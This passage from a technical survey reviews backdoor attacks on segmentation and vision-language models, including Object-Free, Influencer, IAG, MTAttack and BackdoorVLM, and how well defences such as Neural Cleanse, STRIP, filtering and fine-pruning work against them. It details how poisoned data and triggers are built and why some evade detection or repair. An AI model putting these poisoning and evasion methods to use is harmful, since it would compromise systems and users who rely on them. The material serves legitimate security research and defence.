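In the earliest attacks, the attacker had to choose both the class to be mislabeled and the target class before training. In *Object-free backdoor attack and defense on semantic segmentation* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2023), the attacker fixes only the target class before training. The attacker poisons the training data by putting the trigger on different kinds of object and in different positions, always with the same target class. At inference time, the attacker chooses which object the model mislabels by putting the trigger on it. If the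 target class is road, the model labels a car or pedestrian with the trigger on it as road.

This attack fixes the wrong label and lets the attacker choose what receives it, whereas a full-target backdoor in a classifier lets the attacker choose the wrong label for a given image. A single target label, such as "road", may be enough for an attacker who wants to hide objects.

Later papers disagree about how precisely the Object-Free attack lets an attacker choose which objects to change. *ConSeg* (2025) describes the attack as changing the object that carries the trigger. *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025) instead groups it with attacks that change every object of the victim's class, so a trigger on one car would hide all the cars.

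### The Influencer attack: a trigger somewhere else

The Object-Free attack needs a trigger on the victim object, and Abbasi and colleagues describe these triggers as digital. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) put the trigger elsewhere in the scene, because an attacker on a roadside can't control where the cars will be. They used a Hello Kitty picture on a wall or on the road, and trained the model to label cars as road whenever the picture was in view.

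Segmentation models use a pixel's surroundings to decide its class. A grey patch, for example, is more likely to be road if there are lane markings around it. A backdoor trigger becomes part of the surroundings of nearby pixels, so it can change the class the model assigns to them.

Lan and colleagues tried two ways to strengthen the effect. The first was to put the trigger close to the victim in the poisoned images, which makes the connection easier to learn. The second was to give random pixels the labels of other things in the same image. The model can't predict these labels from nearby pixels, so it learns to use more of the image, which gives a distant trigger more influence.

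With 5% of the training images poisoned, the nearby-trigger version had an attack success rate of 82.5% when the trigger was within 60 pixels of a car, but 45.6% when it was 120 to 150 pixels away. The random-label version's rate fell only from 92.5% to 90.8%.

The Influencer attack lets the attacker place the trigger more freely but gives less control over the outcome. The attacker fixes both the victim class and the target class before training, so moving the trigger picture from a wall to the road doesn't change which class disappears from the model's output.

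Lan and colleagues also ran the Object-Free attack on the same task and got an ASR of 60.1%, slightly below the 62.1% for the basic version of their own attack. They give the poisoning rate as 10%, but their own attack's scores match those they report elsewhere for 5%. Their basic version reached 72.3% at 10%, so the Object-Free attack had a lower ASR whichever rate is correct.

An independent test gave a less clear ranking. In *RePAIR*, Brosch and Maag (2026) poisoned 10% of the images in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and trained two kinds of segmentation model on them.

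| Attack | ASR on DeepLabV3+ | ASR on SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Object-Free | 60.83% | 45.32% |
| Influencer, nearby trigger | 88.56% | 26.43% |
| Influencer, random labels | 97.41% | 28.71% |

On SegFormer, a transformer-based model, the Object-Free attack did better than both versions of the Influencer attack. Lan and colleagues had found SegFormer especially vulnerable, with an ASR above 90% for both versions at the same poisoning rate. They used a much smaller SegFormer, which may explain the difference, but the gap is large enough that neither result is strong evidence about segmentation models in general.

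An ASR of 60% means that about 40% of the car's pixels do not get the target label, and a driving system might still detect an obstacle from those pixels. Brosch and Maag tested the Object-Free attack only for relabeling cars as road, which shows whether the trigger works but not whether an attacker can freely choose between cars, people and bicycles.

### Some victims are easier to hide than others

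*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian et al., 2026) provides indirect evidence on whether attackers can choose a model's output at inference time. Besides hiding objects, its attack, BADSEG, can turn one object into another, turn empty road into cars, or relabel a pavement as road. The attacker picks one victim class and one target class for each backdoor before training. The attack success rate for these effects was between 91% and 98% on BDD100K, a driving dataset.

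Those results are for pairs of classes that Zhang and colleagues selected because the model's features for them were similar. When they tried to turn other kinds of object into road, the ASR varied enormously:

| Victim | ASR with road as the target |
|---|---|
| Car | 94.3% |
| Bicycle | 79.7% |
| Bus | 78.5% |
| Person | 75.0% |
| Truck | 72.6% |
| Rider | 40.5% |
| Motorcycle | 40.5% |
| Train | 1.4% |

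The choice of target mattered much less. With cars as the victim, the ASR stayed between 90.6% and 94.3% for eleven targets, including buildings, traffic lights and sky. An Object-Free attacker would have to hide all these kinds of object with one backdoor, which is presumably harder than planting a separate backdoor for each. A high ASR on cars therefore does not reliably indicate how well the attacker could hide a motorcyclist.

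The trigger's position also mattered more for some effects than for others. When BADSEG turned cars into road, the ASR fell from 94.3% with the trigger at the centre of the object to 70.1% with the trigger outside it. When it turned one kind of object into another, the ASR fell only from 93.5% to 90.2%.

BADSEG has a version that affects only the objects carrying the trigger, so the attacker can hide one car and leave the rest of the traffic visible. *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation* describes the same kind of attack on models that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. In each poisoned training image, the attacker puts the trigger on a single object and relabels only that object's pixels, even if other objects of the same class are nearby. The attacker can therefore target individual objects, which AnywhereDoor doesn't allow, but the target class is still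 fixed before training.

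## Controlling models that combine images and language

A vision-language model takes an image and text, such as a question, and replies in text. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks on these models, describes their usual design. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers that represent its content, and a projection module converts these into the form that a language model uses internally for words. The language model processes the converted image and the question together and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and the reply so far. In visual grounding, the task of finding the object that a phrase describes, the model writes the object's location as text, for example "bread" followed by four numbers for the edges of a box around it.

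### Targets without a list of classes

A full-target backdoor in a classifier lets the attacker choose from a fixed list of classes. A vision-language model has no such list, so the attacker's target can't be defined as a single class. If the attacker wants the model to describe a stop sign as a speed limit sign, then "a speed limit sign", "a sign limiting traffic to 30" and many other replies would work.

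The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which replies researchers count as successes. In the BackdoorVLM tests, a planted refusal counts only if it matches a fixed sentence exactly, while a false description of the *Mona Lisa* only has to mention the painting's main subject.

The target can also depend on the image. For example, only some pictures contain someone who fits "the woman on the right", and her location varies between them.

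An output that varies with the image is not necessarily one that the attacker can choose. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, plant a hidden question, q*, that the model answers in place of the user's question q whenever the trigger is present:

f(T(x), q) = f(x, q*).

In one example, a driving system asks the model for the closest object, and the backdoored model names the second closest. The answer varies with the scene, but the attacker chose the hidden question, "which object is second closest?", before training and can't change it later. This is a fixed-target backdoor, much like an all-to-all backdoor in a classifier.

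### IAG: pointing to whatever the attacker describes

*IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor for visual grounding that lets the attacker choose which object the model locates. In one example, a photograph shows French fries and a hamburger, and the user asks the model to locate the fries. The attacker enters "hamburger" into a trigger generator, which alters the photograph slightly, and the model replies with the hamburger's location.

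If o is the attacker's description and g is the generator, the attacker wants

f(x, q) = the location of the object in q, and
f(x + g(o, x), q) = the location of o.

The generator takes the image and the description and produces a faint pattern the size of the image. A clean public copy of the model's word-embedding layer turns the description into numbers, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's copy at inference time.

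The attacker fine-tunes a public model and uploads it for others to download. Li and colleagues are particularly concerned about agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. If a user asks such an agent to close a window, an altered web page could make it click on an advertisement. *VisualTrap* (2025) had already described a backdoor in the grounding of these agents, but Li and colleagues group it with attacks whose targets are static.

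In the web-page scenario, an attacker who controls only one page, or one advertisement on a page, would have to predict the rest of the screenshot, because IAG's pattern covers the whole image and depends on everything in it.

Li and colleagues train the generator and the model together, with a loss that combines three goals. The model should answer correctly on clean images and give the location of the attacker's object on altered ones, and the altered images should look like the originals. To make a poisoned example, they take a photograph in which people have already marked and described several objects. They pick one object as the target, ask the model about a different one, and give the target's location as the correct answer. By default, they poison 5% of the training data.

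Keeping the alteration faint conflicts with making the attack succeed. When Li and colleagues doubled the weight on faintness, the attack success rate in one test fell from 66.9% to 48.7%. Training the generator and the model separately instead of together also reduced the rate, to 50.1%.

### How often IAG works

The table shows the ASR for three models, with their accuracy on clean images after backdooring in brackets. The first five datasets contain photographs, and ShowUI contains screenshots of web pages. For photographs, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than 0.5. For screenshots, the centre of the box must fall inside the target.

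| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL-2.5 | Ferret |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 58.9% (80.7%) | 66.9% (89.5%) | 48.9% (85.3%) |
| RefCOCO+ | 54.7% (71.4%) | 68.1% (84.1%) | 40.7% (78.5%) |
| RefCOCOg | 47.3% (77.6%) | 50.2% (84.6%) | 35.3% (81.7%) |
| MSCOCO, class names only | 40.2% (55.3%) | 46.7% (69.9%) | 29.0% (51.2%) |
| Flickr30k Entities | 40.0% (73.2%) | 45.8% (80.3%) | 53.8% (77.5%) |
| ShowUI | 25.7% (61.0%) | 32.3% (75.7%) | 34.7% (77.7%) |

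These rates are far below the near-perfect scores of Marksman and Imperio on classifiers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the many objects and descriptions that first appear during testing. Part of the shortfall arises simply because the model also misses some objects when a user asks for them directly. InternVL finds 89.5% of the objects that users request in RefCOCO, so an ASR of 66.9% is about three-quarters of what one could reasonably expect. On web pages, which can contain hundreds of buttons and links, the ASR of all three models is less than half of their clean accuracy.

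The backdoor lowers clean accuracy by less than three points on the main test images and by up to 4.2 points on the additional test sets in the supplement to *IAG*. InternVL's score on MMBench, a general test of questions about images, fell from 82.7 to 78.4. Fine-tuning the model on a narrow task may have caused some of that loss even without a backdoor.

Li and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment missing for Marksman by training the generator against a model without a backdoor. With LLaVA, the ASR was 3.9% on RefCOCO, compared with 58.9% for the full attack. On Flickr30k Entities it was 16.7%, compared with 40.0%. Ordinary adversarial perturbations did about as badly as the generator alone, but the search for them was short, and a more thorough one might do better. The backdoor therefore accounts for most of IAG's success, though its share varies by dataset.

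### What the generator contributes

Li and colleagues adapted several attacks on classifiers to visual grounding to compare them with IAG. On the three RefCOCO datasets, Imperio came within five points of IAG with LLaVA and InternVL, and beat it once, by 52.4% to 50.2%. With Ferret, Imperio trailed by 5.9 to 13.3 points on the same datasets. IAG led Imperio by 5.7 to 11.3 points on Flickr30k Entities, and on ShowUI with InternVL it scored 32.3% to Imperio's 16.0%. Marksman scored between 5% and 16% with LLaVA and InternVL, but up to 47.7% with Ferret.

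Fixed triggers did surprisingly well in a test, described in the supplement, that gave each target in the training data its own patch. For a new description, the attacker used the patch whose target was closest in meaning. Three existing attacks adapted this way scored between 42.5% and 47.8% on RefCOCO with InternVL, compared with 66.9% for IAG. One-to-N, which also uses fixed triggers, scored only 3.8%, so how an attacker handles new descriptions can greatly affect the result.

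Another test removed the photograph and gave the model only the generator's pattern. The ASR on RefCOCO fell by less than four points, to 63.0%. The pattern must contain a good deal of information about the scene, since the model could hardly locate an object from its name alone. The generator may have learned to act partly as an object detector, finding the object and marking its position.

Li and colleagues reject this explanation because the model's accuracy still falls by more than 50 points when the attacker describes something that isn't in the picture. This drop shows that the pattern disrupts the model's answer, but not that the attacker controls where the model points, because an absent object has no correct location. The drop could also occur if the generator usually marks a position and produces something misleading when there is nothing to mark.

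The attack transfers well between similar datasets. A model backdoored using RefCOCO had an ASR of 63.2% on RefCOCO+ and 53.7% on RefCOCOg. The model backdoored using RefCOCOg itself had a slightly lower ASR on RefCOCOg, 50.2%. All three datasets contain descriptions of objects in everyday photographs. Li and colleagues also give examples of InternVL, backdoored using RefCOCO, pointing to the attacker's targets on web pages and app screens, but they report no success rate for these screenshots.

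### Choosing one of a thousand sentences

IAG's generator can also make a model give the written answer an attacker wants. Li and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from a collection of hate speech and trained LLaVA to output whichever one the attacker chose, regardless of what the user asked about the image. The attack succeeded 95.5% of the time on one set of questions and 95.0% on another.

This is a much higher rate than for locations, although a sentence seems like a more complicated output than a box. The difference is that all 1,000 sentences appeared in the training data, so the model could learn them as fixed outputs, almost like the classes of a classifier, whereas it has to work out a location afresh for each picture. The experiment shows that an attacker can choose from a long list of planted sentences, but it doesn't test whether the attacker could enter a new sentence and have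 the model repeat it.

### MTAttack: keeping several triggers apart

IAG requires control of the victim's fine-tuning. The attack in *MTAttack* gives the attacker fewer targets but needs less access. The attacker adds poisoned images and captions to the fine-tuning data, and the victim fine-tunes the model as usual. The attacker also needs a copy of the victim's vision encoder, which is often easy to get because many vision-language models use an unmodified public encoder such as CLIP.

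The attack uses one fixed trigger per target, each a pattern covering the whole image. A trigger only has to move the image away from ordinary images in the encoder's feature space, into a region that the language model can learn to associate with the target text. The image's features don't have to resemble those of the target. Several triggers can coexist if each has its own region.

Write E for the encoder and v_i for trigger number i. Each region has a centre p_i, and p_0 is the centre for unaltered images. The number s(i, k) measures how similar the features of an image with trigger i are to centre k. The attacker adjusts all the triggers and centres together to reduce

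−Σ_i log [exp s(i, i) / Σ_k exp s(i, k)] + λ Σ_i ‖E(x + v_i) − p_i‖²,

averaged over many images x. The first sum is small when every triggered image is close to its own centre and far from all the others, including the centre for unaltered images. The second pulls the images with the same trigger into a tight cluster. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Once the triggers are ready, the attacker pairs each of them with a target caption in the poisoned data.

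The targets in the main experiments were captions describing four famous people. The researchers compared MTAttack with five single-target methods, using each method repeatedly with a different pattern for every target. Besides the ASR, they measured the target confusion rate, which is the share of replies that contain the wrong one of the attacker's targets. The table gives the ASR on Flickr30k with four targets, and the confusion rate in brackets.

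| Trigger | MiniGPT-v2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint overlaid pictures | 72.0% (27.3%) | 92.4% (7.4%) | 45.5% (46.1%) |
| Sine waves | 21.0% (54.8%) | 27.9% (69.4%) | 7.8% (24.9%) |
| Reflections | 24.8% (61.5%) | 48.2% (50.3%) | 22.1% (52.7%) |
| Warps | 21.5% (64.2%) | 10.0% (31.2%) | 24.8% (72.4%) |
| VL-Trojan (optimised one at a time) | 75.8% (22.5%) | 92.2% (7.7%) | 40.8% (46.2%) |
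| MTAttack (optimised together) | 99.0% (0.2%) | 98.1% (1.9%) | 95.6% (4.3%) |

The sine-wave triggers on LLaVA clearly interfered with one another. With one target, their attack success rate was 93.0%. With four, the model still produced one of the attacker's captions 97% of the time, but it produced the intended one in only 27.9% of cases, barely better than chance, so the attacker had almost no control over which caption the model produced.

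MTAttack's lead is smaller on LLaVA than on the other models. Faint overlaid pictures, which need no optimisation, came within six points of it. In the largest test, with eight targets, MTAttack reached 96.8% and the overlaid pictures 92.8%. On Qwen, the older methods often failed even with a single target, so interference can't be the only reason for their low scores. VL-Trojan had an ASR of 4.0% with one target and 40.8% with four. This odd increase may be partly due to the number of poisoned images, which was 400 for the single target but 800 for each of the four.

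The attack works almost as well with only one of the two sums in the formula. On LLaVA with four targets and MSCOCO images, the attack success rate was 99.4% with both sums, 98.8% with only the first and 98.5% with only the second.

Because the triggers don't imitate their targets, an attacker can prepare them before choosing the targets. The researchers reused four triggers with captions for a speed limit, a pedestrian crossing, a left turn and a stop sign, and the attack success rate on Qwen was 96.8%. But changing the captions required new poisoned data and another round of fine-tuning, so the attacker couldn't add targets at inference time.

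The poisoned data and all these tests used the same instruction, to describe the image in detail. The tests don't show what happens when a user asks something more specific, such as whether the road ahead is clear. Eight targets is also a small number compared with the 1,000 sentences in IAG's experiment or the 1,000 classes that data-poisoning attacks have reached in classifiers.

### Which false outputs are easiest to plant

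MTAttack and IAG each test one kind of output, so it is hard to tell whether some kinds are easier to plant than others. *BackdoorVLM* compares several kinds on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, with every target fixed before training. Two affect only the reply's wording, making the model either refuse to answer or add a planted sentence to an otherwise normal answer. Two others change what the model reports seeing. In concept substitution, the model describes a car as a banana, for example, and leaves the rest of the answer intact. In perceptual hijack, the model responds to any image as if it were the *Mona Lisa*.

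The table shows the ASR with about 1% of the training data poisoned, for LLaVA first and then Qwen.

| Trigger | Refusal | Added sentence | Car becomes banana | Image becomes *Mona Lisa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual word in the question | 100% / 99.9% | 100% / 100% | 73.0% / 77.5% | 98.4% / 99.0% |
| Small patch in the image | 0% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 17.1% / 19.9% | 0.6% / 3.0% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 97.3% / 64.3% | 93.5% / 29.9% | 70.2% / 36.3% | 93.8% / 72.2% |
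| Word and patch together | 100% / 100% | 99.2% / 99.9% | 77.5% / 38.8% | 98.7% / 98.5% |

Replacing the whole scene is easier than changing one object in it, at least when the trigger works at all. Similarly, attacks on object detectors succeed more often at making every object vanish than at relabelling one class. Turning a car into a banana is also an extreme change, and a swap between two vehicles might be easier to learn.

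Even the 17.1% for the patch on LLaVA overstates the backdoor's effect, because the same model called cars bananas in 11.2% of tests without a trigger. It had partly learned the false association but not the trigger meant to activate it.

The two perceptual targets also seem to depend on different parts of the model. With 5% of the data poisoned and a patch as the trigger, fine-tuning only LLaVA's vision encoder gave an ASR of 85.6% for the *Mona Lisa* and 41.4% for the banana. Fine-tuning only the language model gave 45.7% for the *Mona Lisa* and 64.0% for the banana. Fine-tuning the whole model worked best for both targets.

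Text triggers are much more reliable than image triggers at a 1% poisoning rate. When the researchers trained LLaVA to refuse in response to a word and a patch together, the word alone always caused a refusal and the patch alone never did. Patches are weak at this rate mostly because there are too few poisoned examples. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% increased the patch's ASR on LLaVA from 0% to 99.0% for refusals and from 0.6% to 65.4% for the *Mona Lisa*.

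A text trigger is also of little use to an attacker who can't edit the question. In a driving system, for example, the software would normally supply the question. The lower success rates of image triggers are therefore the ones that matter for attacks on perception.

### Targets, effects and open-ended requests

The attacks differ in which of the three kinds of flexibility they give the attacker at inference time:

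| Attack | Choice of target | Choice of effect | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAG, locations | Any object in the image | No | Yes, with moderate success |
| IAG, written answers | 1,000 planted sentences | No | Not tested |
| MTAttack | Up to eight planted captions | Not tested | No |
| Attacks in BackdoorVLM | No | No | No |
| Phantasia | No | No | No |

None of these experiments demonstrates an attacker choosing between different kinds of effect. An attacker using IAG can redirect the model's answer to another object but can't make the same model output the false answer that no pedestrian is present. MTAttack could probably offer this choice, because nothing in its design prevents one trigger from causing a refusal and another from causing a false description.

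IAG comes closest to accepting open-ended requests, since the attacker can describe objects in new words and in new pictures. Li and colleagues don't report separate success rates for descriptions that were and weren't in the training data, so it is uncertain how well IAG handles new ones. Imperio was tested on both kinds separately, and it succeeded less often with new wordings.

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) describes another way to make a model output labels that were absent from backdoor training, by manipulating the intermediate concepts the model uses to reach its answer. To choose any output at inference time, the attacker must also be able to specify the label once the model is in use.

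## Detecting and removing backdoors that have many targets

Researchers designed most well-known backdoor defences for backdoors with a single target. Each defence relies on a side effect of such a backdoor, such as one class becoming unusually easy to reach or the trigger overriding everything else in the image. Adding targets removes some of these side effects but not others, so a defence that fails against one backdoor with many targets may still work against another.

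A defender's options also depend on what they can access. Someone who downloads a trained model usually can't inspect the training data, but can test the model before using it, check or filter each incoming image, or retrain the model slightly to try to remove any backdoor.

### Neural Cleanse: ten small triggers and no outlier

Neural Cleanse, a detection method from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class. Without a backdoor, the patch usually has to be fairly large to outweigh the object in the image. With a backdoor, a small patch can be enough, so the patch for the attacker's target class should be much smaller than the others.

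An outlier test then decides whether any patch is suspiciously small. If s_c is the size of the patch for class c and m is the median size, the anomaly index is

A_c = |s_c − m| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median of |s_c − m| over all the classes. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. An unusually small patch with an index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor.

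Here are invented patch sizes, in pixels, for two backdoored models with ten classes:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target (class 10) | 98 | 104 | 91 | 110 | 95 | 102 | 107 | 89 | 100 | 12 |
| Ten targets | 12 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 12 |

In the first model, the median is 99 and the MAD is 6.5. Class 10 has an anomaly index of 87 / (1.4826 × 6.5), or about 9.0, and no other class exceeds 1.2. In the second model, the median is 12 and the MAD is 1, so the smallest patch, at 10 pixels, has an index of only 1.3. Neural Cleanse would not flag the second model, although an attacker could make it output any class with a patch of about 12 pixels.

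The test falls short here because it only compares classes with one another. A defender who knew that clean models of this type need patches of about 100 pixels would find the second model more suspicious than the first.

An all-to-all backdoor defeats the test differently. Its single trigger sends images from each class to a different target class, so no small patch sends every image to the same class. The reconstructed patches are presumably all large, so knowing the normal size wouldn't help. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that a single target class had a much smaller patch than the other classes, but with several targets the patch sizes were similar and Neural Cleanse judged the model clean. Doan and colleagues report that Marksman also stayed under the detection threshold on all four of their datasets.

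### STRIP: does the trigger override the rest of the image?

STRIP checks images while the model is in use. It blends a suspect image with several others and looks at how much the model's output changes. A clean picture of a stop sign blended with pictures of other signs should produce a variety of labels. If the picture contains a trigger that survives the blending, the model keeps giving the target label. STRIP measures this variety by the entropy of the model's output, −Σ p(c) log p(c), and flags images whose entropy is unusually low.

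Two later methods use the same idea. SCALE-UP multiplies the image's pixel values, and IBD-PSC amplifies some of the model's internal parameters. Both treat an unchanged prediction as a sign of a trigger.

In principle, these tests should still work when the attacker has many triggers. If the trigger for "keep right" survives blending, the model will predict "keep right" each time, even if other triggers produce other outputs. All-to-all backdoors are harder to detect because their output depends on the true class as well as the trigger. Blending obscures the true class, so the model's predictions vary much as they would for a clean image.

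STRIP's results against full-target backdoors are mixed. Doan and colleagues found that clean images and images with Marksman's triggers had similar entropy, probably because Marksman computes a faint pattern for each image and blending in a second image weakens it. STRIP did better against the data-poisoning attack by Schneider and colleagues. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of clean images, it caught 61% of images with the black and white squares and 32% of those with the faint version. Both rates are well above the 10% for clean images, but Schneider and colleagues count the result as a failure because of the false alarms, and rejecting one clean image in ten would be impractical for most uses.

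Wang and colleagues tested IBD-PSC against all-to-X backdoors and One-to-N, in which the attacker selects a target by choosing the trigger. After the defence, One-to-N's attack success rate (ASR) was below 40% whether it had two, five, eight or ten targets. The all-to-X backdoor's ASR was 5.9% with two targets but 72.5% with ten. It averaged 43.0% with five targets and 51.6% with eight, but varied so much between runs that the defence must have worked in some and failed in others.

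Wang and colleagues explain that One-to-N is essentially several single-target backdoors in one model, and each of its triggers still overrides the image. One-to-N is also a weak attack even without a defence. Chow and colleagues measured an attack success rate of only 69.2% on CIFAR-10, so a rate below 40% after a defence is less of a success than it appears.

### Finding the poisoned images in the training data

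If a dataset contains several hundred stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit", those images share something that the real speed-limit signs lack. The spectral signatures method looks for such a group within each label. It computes a trained network's internal features for all the images with a given label, finds the direction in which the features vary most, and removes the images that lie furthest along it.

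Spreading the poisoned images over many classes weakens this signal. Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 5,000 images and the attacker adds 500 poisoned images. If they all have one target, they make up about 9% of the images labelled as that class. If they are divided among ten targets, they make up only about 1% of each class and may no longer determine the direction of greatest variation. In the smallest attack by Schneider and colleagues on ImageNet-1K, each class had two poisoned images among roughly 1,300. They also point out that SPECTRE, a related method, is designed to remove images from only one class. It could therefore find at most 0.1% of their poisoned images.

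Doan and colleagues tested spectral signatures on 5,000 clean images and 500 images with Marksman's triggers, and the two groups' scores overlapped. This result matters little in Marksman's main scenario, where the victim receives a finished model and has no poisoned training set to clean.

Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for poisoned images during training. The network's loss normally falls faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, because a rule like "a yellow square means speed limit" is easier to learn than the differences between 43 types of sign. The method sets aside the images with the lowest loss early in training and later trains the network to unlearn them.

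A backdoor with more targets is harder for the network to learn. Wang and colleagues saw the loss on poisoned images fall rapidly early in training only when there was one target. With ten targets, the loss was higher on poisoned images than on clean ones. The random squares that Schneider and colleagues used as a baseline would presumably also escape detection that relies on this early fall, because the network learned them only late in training.

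### Six defences against all-to-X backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested six defences on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with a white square in 5% of its images: Neural Cleanse, Anti-Backdoor Learning, SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC, fine-pruning, and the Victim and the Beneficiary. The last of these, like Anti-Backdoor Learning, exploits the fact that models learn poisoned images faster. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC only detect triggers, so the researchers used them to pick out suspicious training images and then made the model unlearn those images.

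With one target, every defence cut the ASR from 97.4% to below 12.1%. With two, five, eight or ten targets, the ASR stayed above 70% in half of the tests, and no defence worked reliably. The Victim and the Beneficiary, for example, left an ASR of 0.7% with one target, 4.6% with two, 58.9% with five and 85.7% with eight.

Fine-pruning fails for much the same reason as STRIP. Because an all-to-X backdoor depends on the true class, it uses the same neurons that recognise objects in clean images. Fine-pruning removes only neurons that are inactive on clean images, so it leaves much of the backdoor in place.

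This test is good evidence that a more complicated payload is harder to remove, but the attacker in it can't choose the outcome. Each trigger of a full-target backdoor sends every image to a single label, which is the simple behaviour that several of these defences look for. The comparison with One-to-N suggests that the results can't be assumed to apply to full-target backdoors.

The defences also did better when the attacker poisoned fewer images. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced the ASR to below 4% for every number of targets tested, from two to ten. At 0.6%, it left an ASR of 44.1% with ten targets, or 61.7% when the attacker used the optimised class mapping. This is possibly because Wang and colleagues set the method to unlearn 1% of the training images, which could include every poisoned image at the lowest poisoning rate.

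### Filtering images

The simplest defence against a faint trigger is to alter every image slightly before the model receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice. A mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood, and a median filter uses the median.

Chow and colleagues tested these filters and six model-repair methods against Marksman and Imperio on TinyImageNet. They tuned each defence to be as effective as it could be, letting clean accuracy fall by about five points where possible.

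| Defence | Marksman: ASR | Marksman: clean accuracy | Imperio: ASR | Imperio: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 53.87% | 99.43% | 54.39% |
| JPEG compression | 1.64% | 54.02% | 84.47% | 53.20% |
| Mean filter | 3.76% | 10.72% | 99.82% | 14.97% |
| Median filter | 5.95% | 18.58% | 99.75% | 24.62% |
| Fine-tuning | 5.54% | 49.64% | 96.32% | 43.62% |
| Pruning | 99.98% | 49.36% | 99.78% | 49.30% |
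| Fine-pruning | 5.48% | 48.67% | 97.26% | 43.36% |
| I-BAU | 0.49% | 0.47% | 0.34% | 0.47% |
| CLP | 99.76% | 53.07% | 99.86% | 53.22% |
| RNP | 23.49% | 36.49% | 95.03% | 37.83% |

JPEG compression almost completely stopped Marksman without reducing clean accuracy, even though the attack otherwise has a near-perfect ASR. A website that recompresses uploaded pictures might therefore block Marksman unintentionally.

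Imperio kept most of its ASR under the same compression. Its generator has an extra layer that smooths the pattern to make it less visible, and a smooth pattern contains less of the fine detail that JPEG discards. Results with the mean filter support this explanation. The filter blurred the small pictures so badly that the model correctly classified only 15% of them, yet Imperio succeeded 99.82% of the time. Marksman doesn't smooth its patterns, which probably rely more on differences between neighbouring pixels.

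Filters also fail against AnywhereDoor, the attack on object detectors. The table shows the ASR that *AnywhereDoor* reports for each type of request, using Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC.

| Measure | No defence | JPEG compression | Median filter | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 53.1 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| ASR, remove all | 97.5% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 61.1% | 61.1% |
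| ASR, remove one class | 86.2% | 87.4% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 61.8% | 62.2% |
| ASR, mislabel all | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| ASR, mislabel one class | 80.6% | 79.6% | 82.2% | 69.6% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| ASR, invent objects | 88.8% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 82.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |

The median filter made the attack slightly more successful, perhaps because it removed detail from the real objects while leaving the trigger intact. It did little harm to the detector, whose input images are much larger than TinyImageNet's 64 × 64 pixels. NEO, another defence, tries to find the trigger and cover it, but never lowered an ASR by more than 1.5 points. AnywhereDoor repeats its trigger all over the image, so covering one copy leaves many others.

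JPEG compression is unlikely to stay effective even against attacks like Marksman, because an attacker who knows about a filter can account for it during training. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on backdoors designed to survive compression.

### Repairing the model

Fine-tuning on clean images, the most basic repair, reduced Marksman's ASR on TinyImageNet to 5.54% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Imperio's ASR was still 96.32% after fine-tuning, and clean accuracy fell by 10.8 points, twice the drop Chow and colleagues had meant to allow.

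Chow and colleagues attribute Imperio's resistance to training on varied wordings, which taught the model to respond to a range of similar patterns instead of one exact pattern. They tested this with RNP, a repair that tries to find and prune the backdoor's neurons. Versions of Imperio trained with varied wordings were much harder to repair than versions trained without them, while adding the list of classes to the prompt made no difference. RNP reduced the ASR of a simpler attack, which had one learned trigger per class, to zero after a small further loss of accuracy. Varied wordings therefore seem to explain at least part of Imperio's resistance to repair, although this experiment did not cover JPEG compression.

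The other repairs worked poorly against both attacks. CLP, which prunes parts of the network that are unusually sensitive to changes in the input, barely affected accuracy or the backdoor. I-BAU, which looks for patterns that mislead the model and trains it to ignore them, left a classifier that did no better than guessing, so an ASR near zero does not show that it removed the backdoor.

The same caution applies to pruning the object detector. Pruning reduced mAP from 53.1 to 18.3, so the detector missed many real objects even without a trigger. The 90.0% ASR for mislabelling everything is also misleading, since the scoring rule appears to count an object that vanishes as mislabelled. Fine-tuning raised mAP slightly, but the ASRs remained between 69.6% and 95.5%. Fine-tuning worked best against attacks that mislabel one class as another, which were also the least reliable before the repair.

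Fine-pruning prunes the detector and then fine-tunes it, which should restore the lost accuracy, but the fine-tuning raised mAP by only 0.3. Either the pruning removed too much or the fine-tuning was too brief, and a defender would have kept working on the detector.

### Repairing a model with a thousand targets

Schneider and colleagues tested four repairs on their ImageNet-1K classifier: fine-tuning, fine-pruning, retraining with the patches from Neural Cleanse, and neural attention distillation (NAD). NAD fine-tunes one copy of the model, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal activity. The defender had 1% of the clean training data, about 12,800 images, and stopped if clean accuracy fell by more than 2%.

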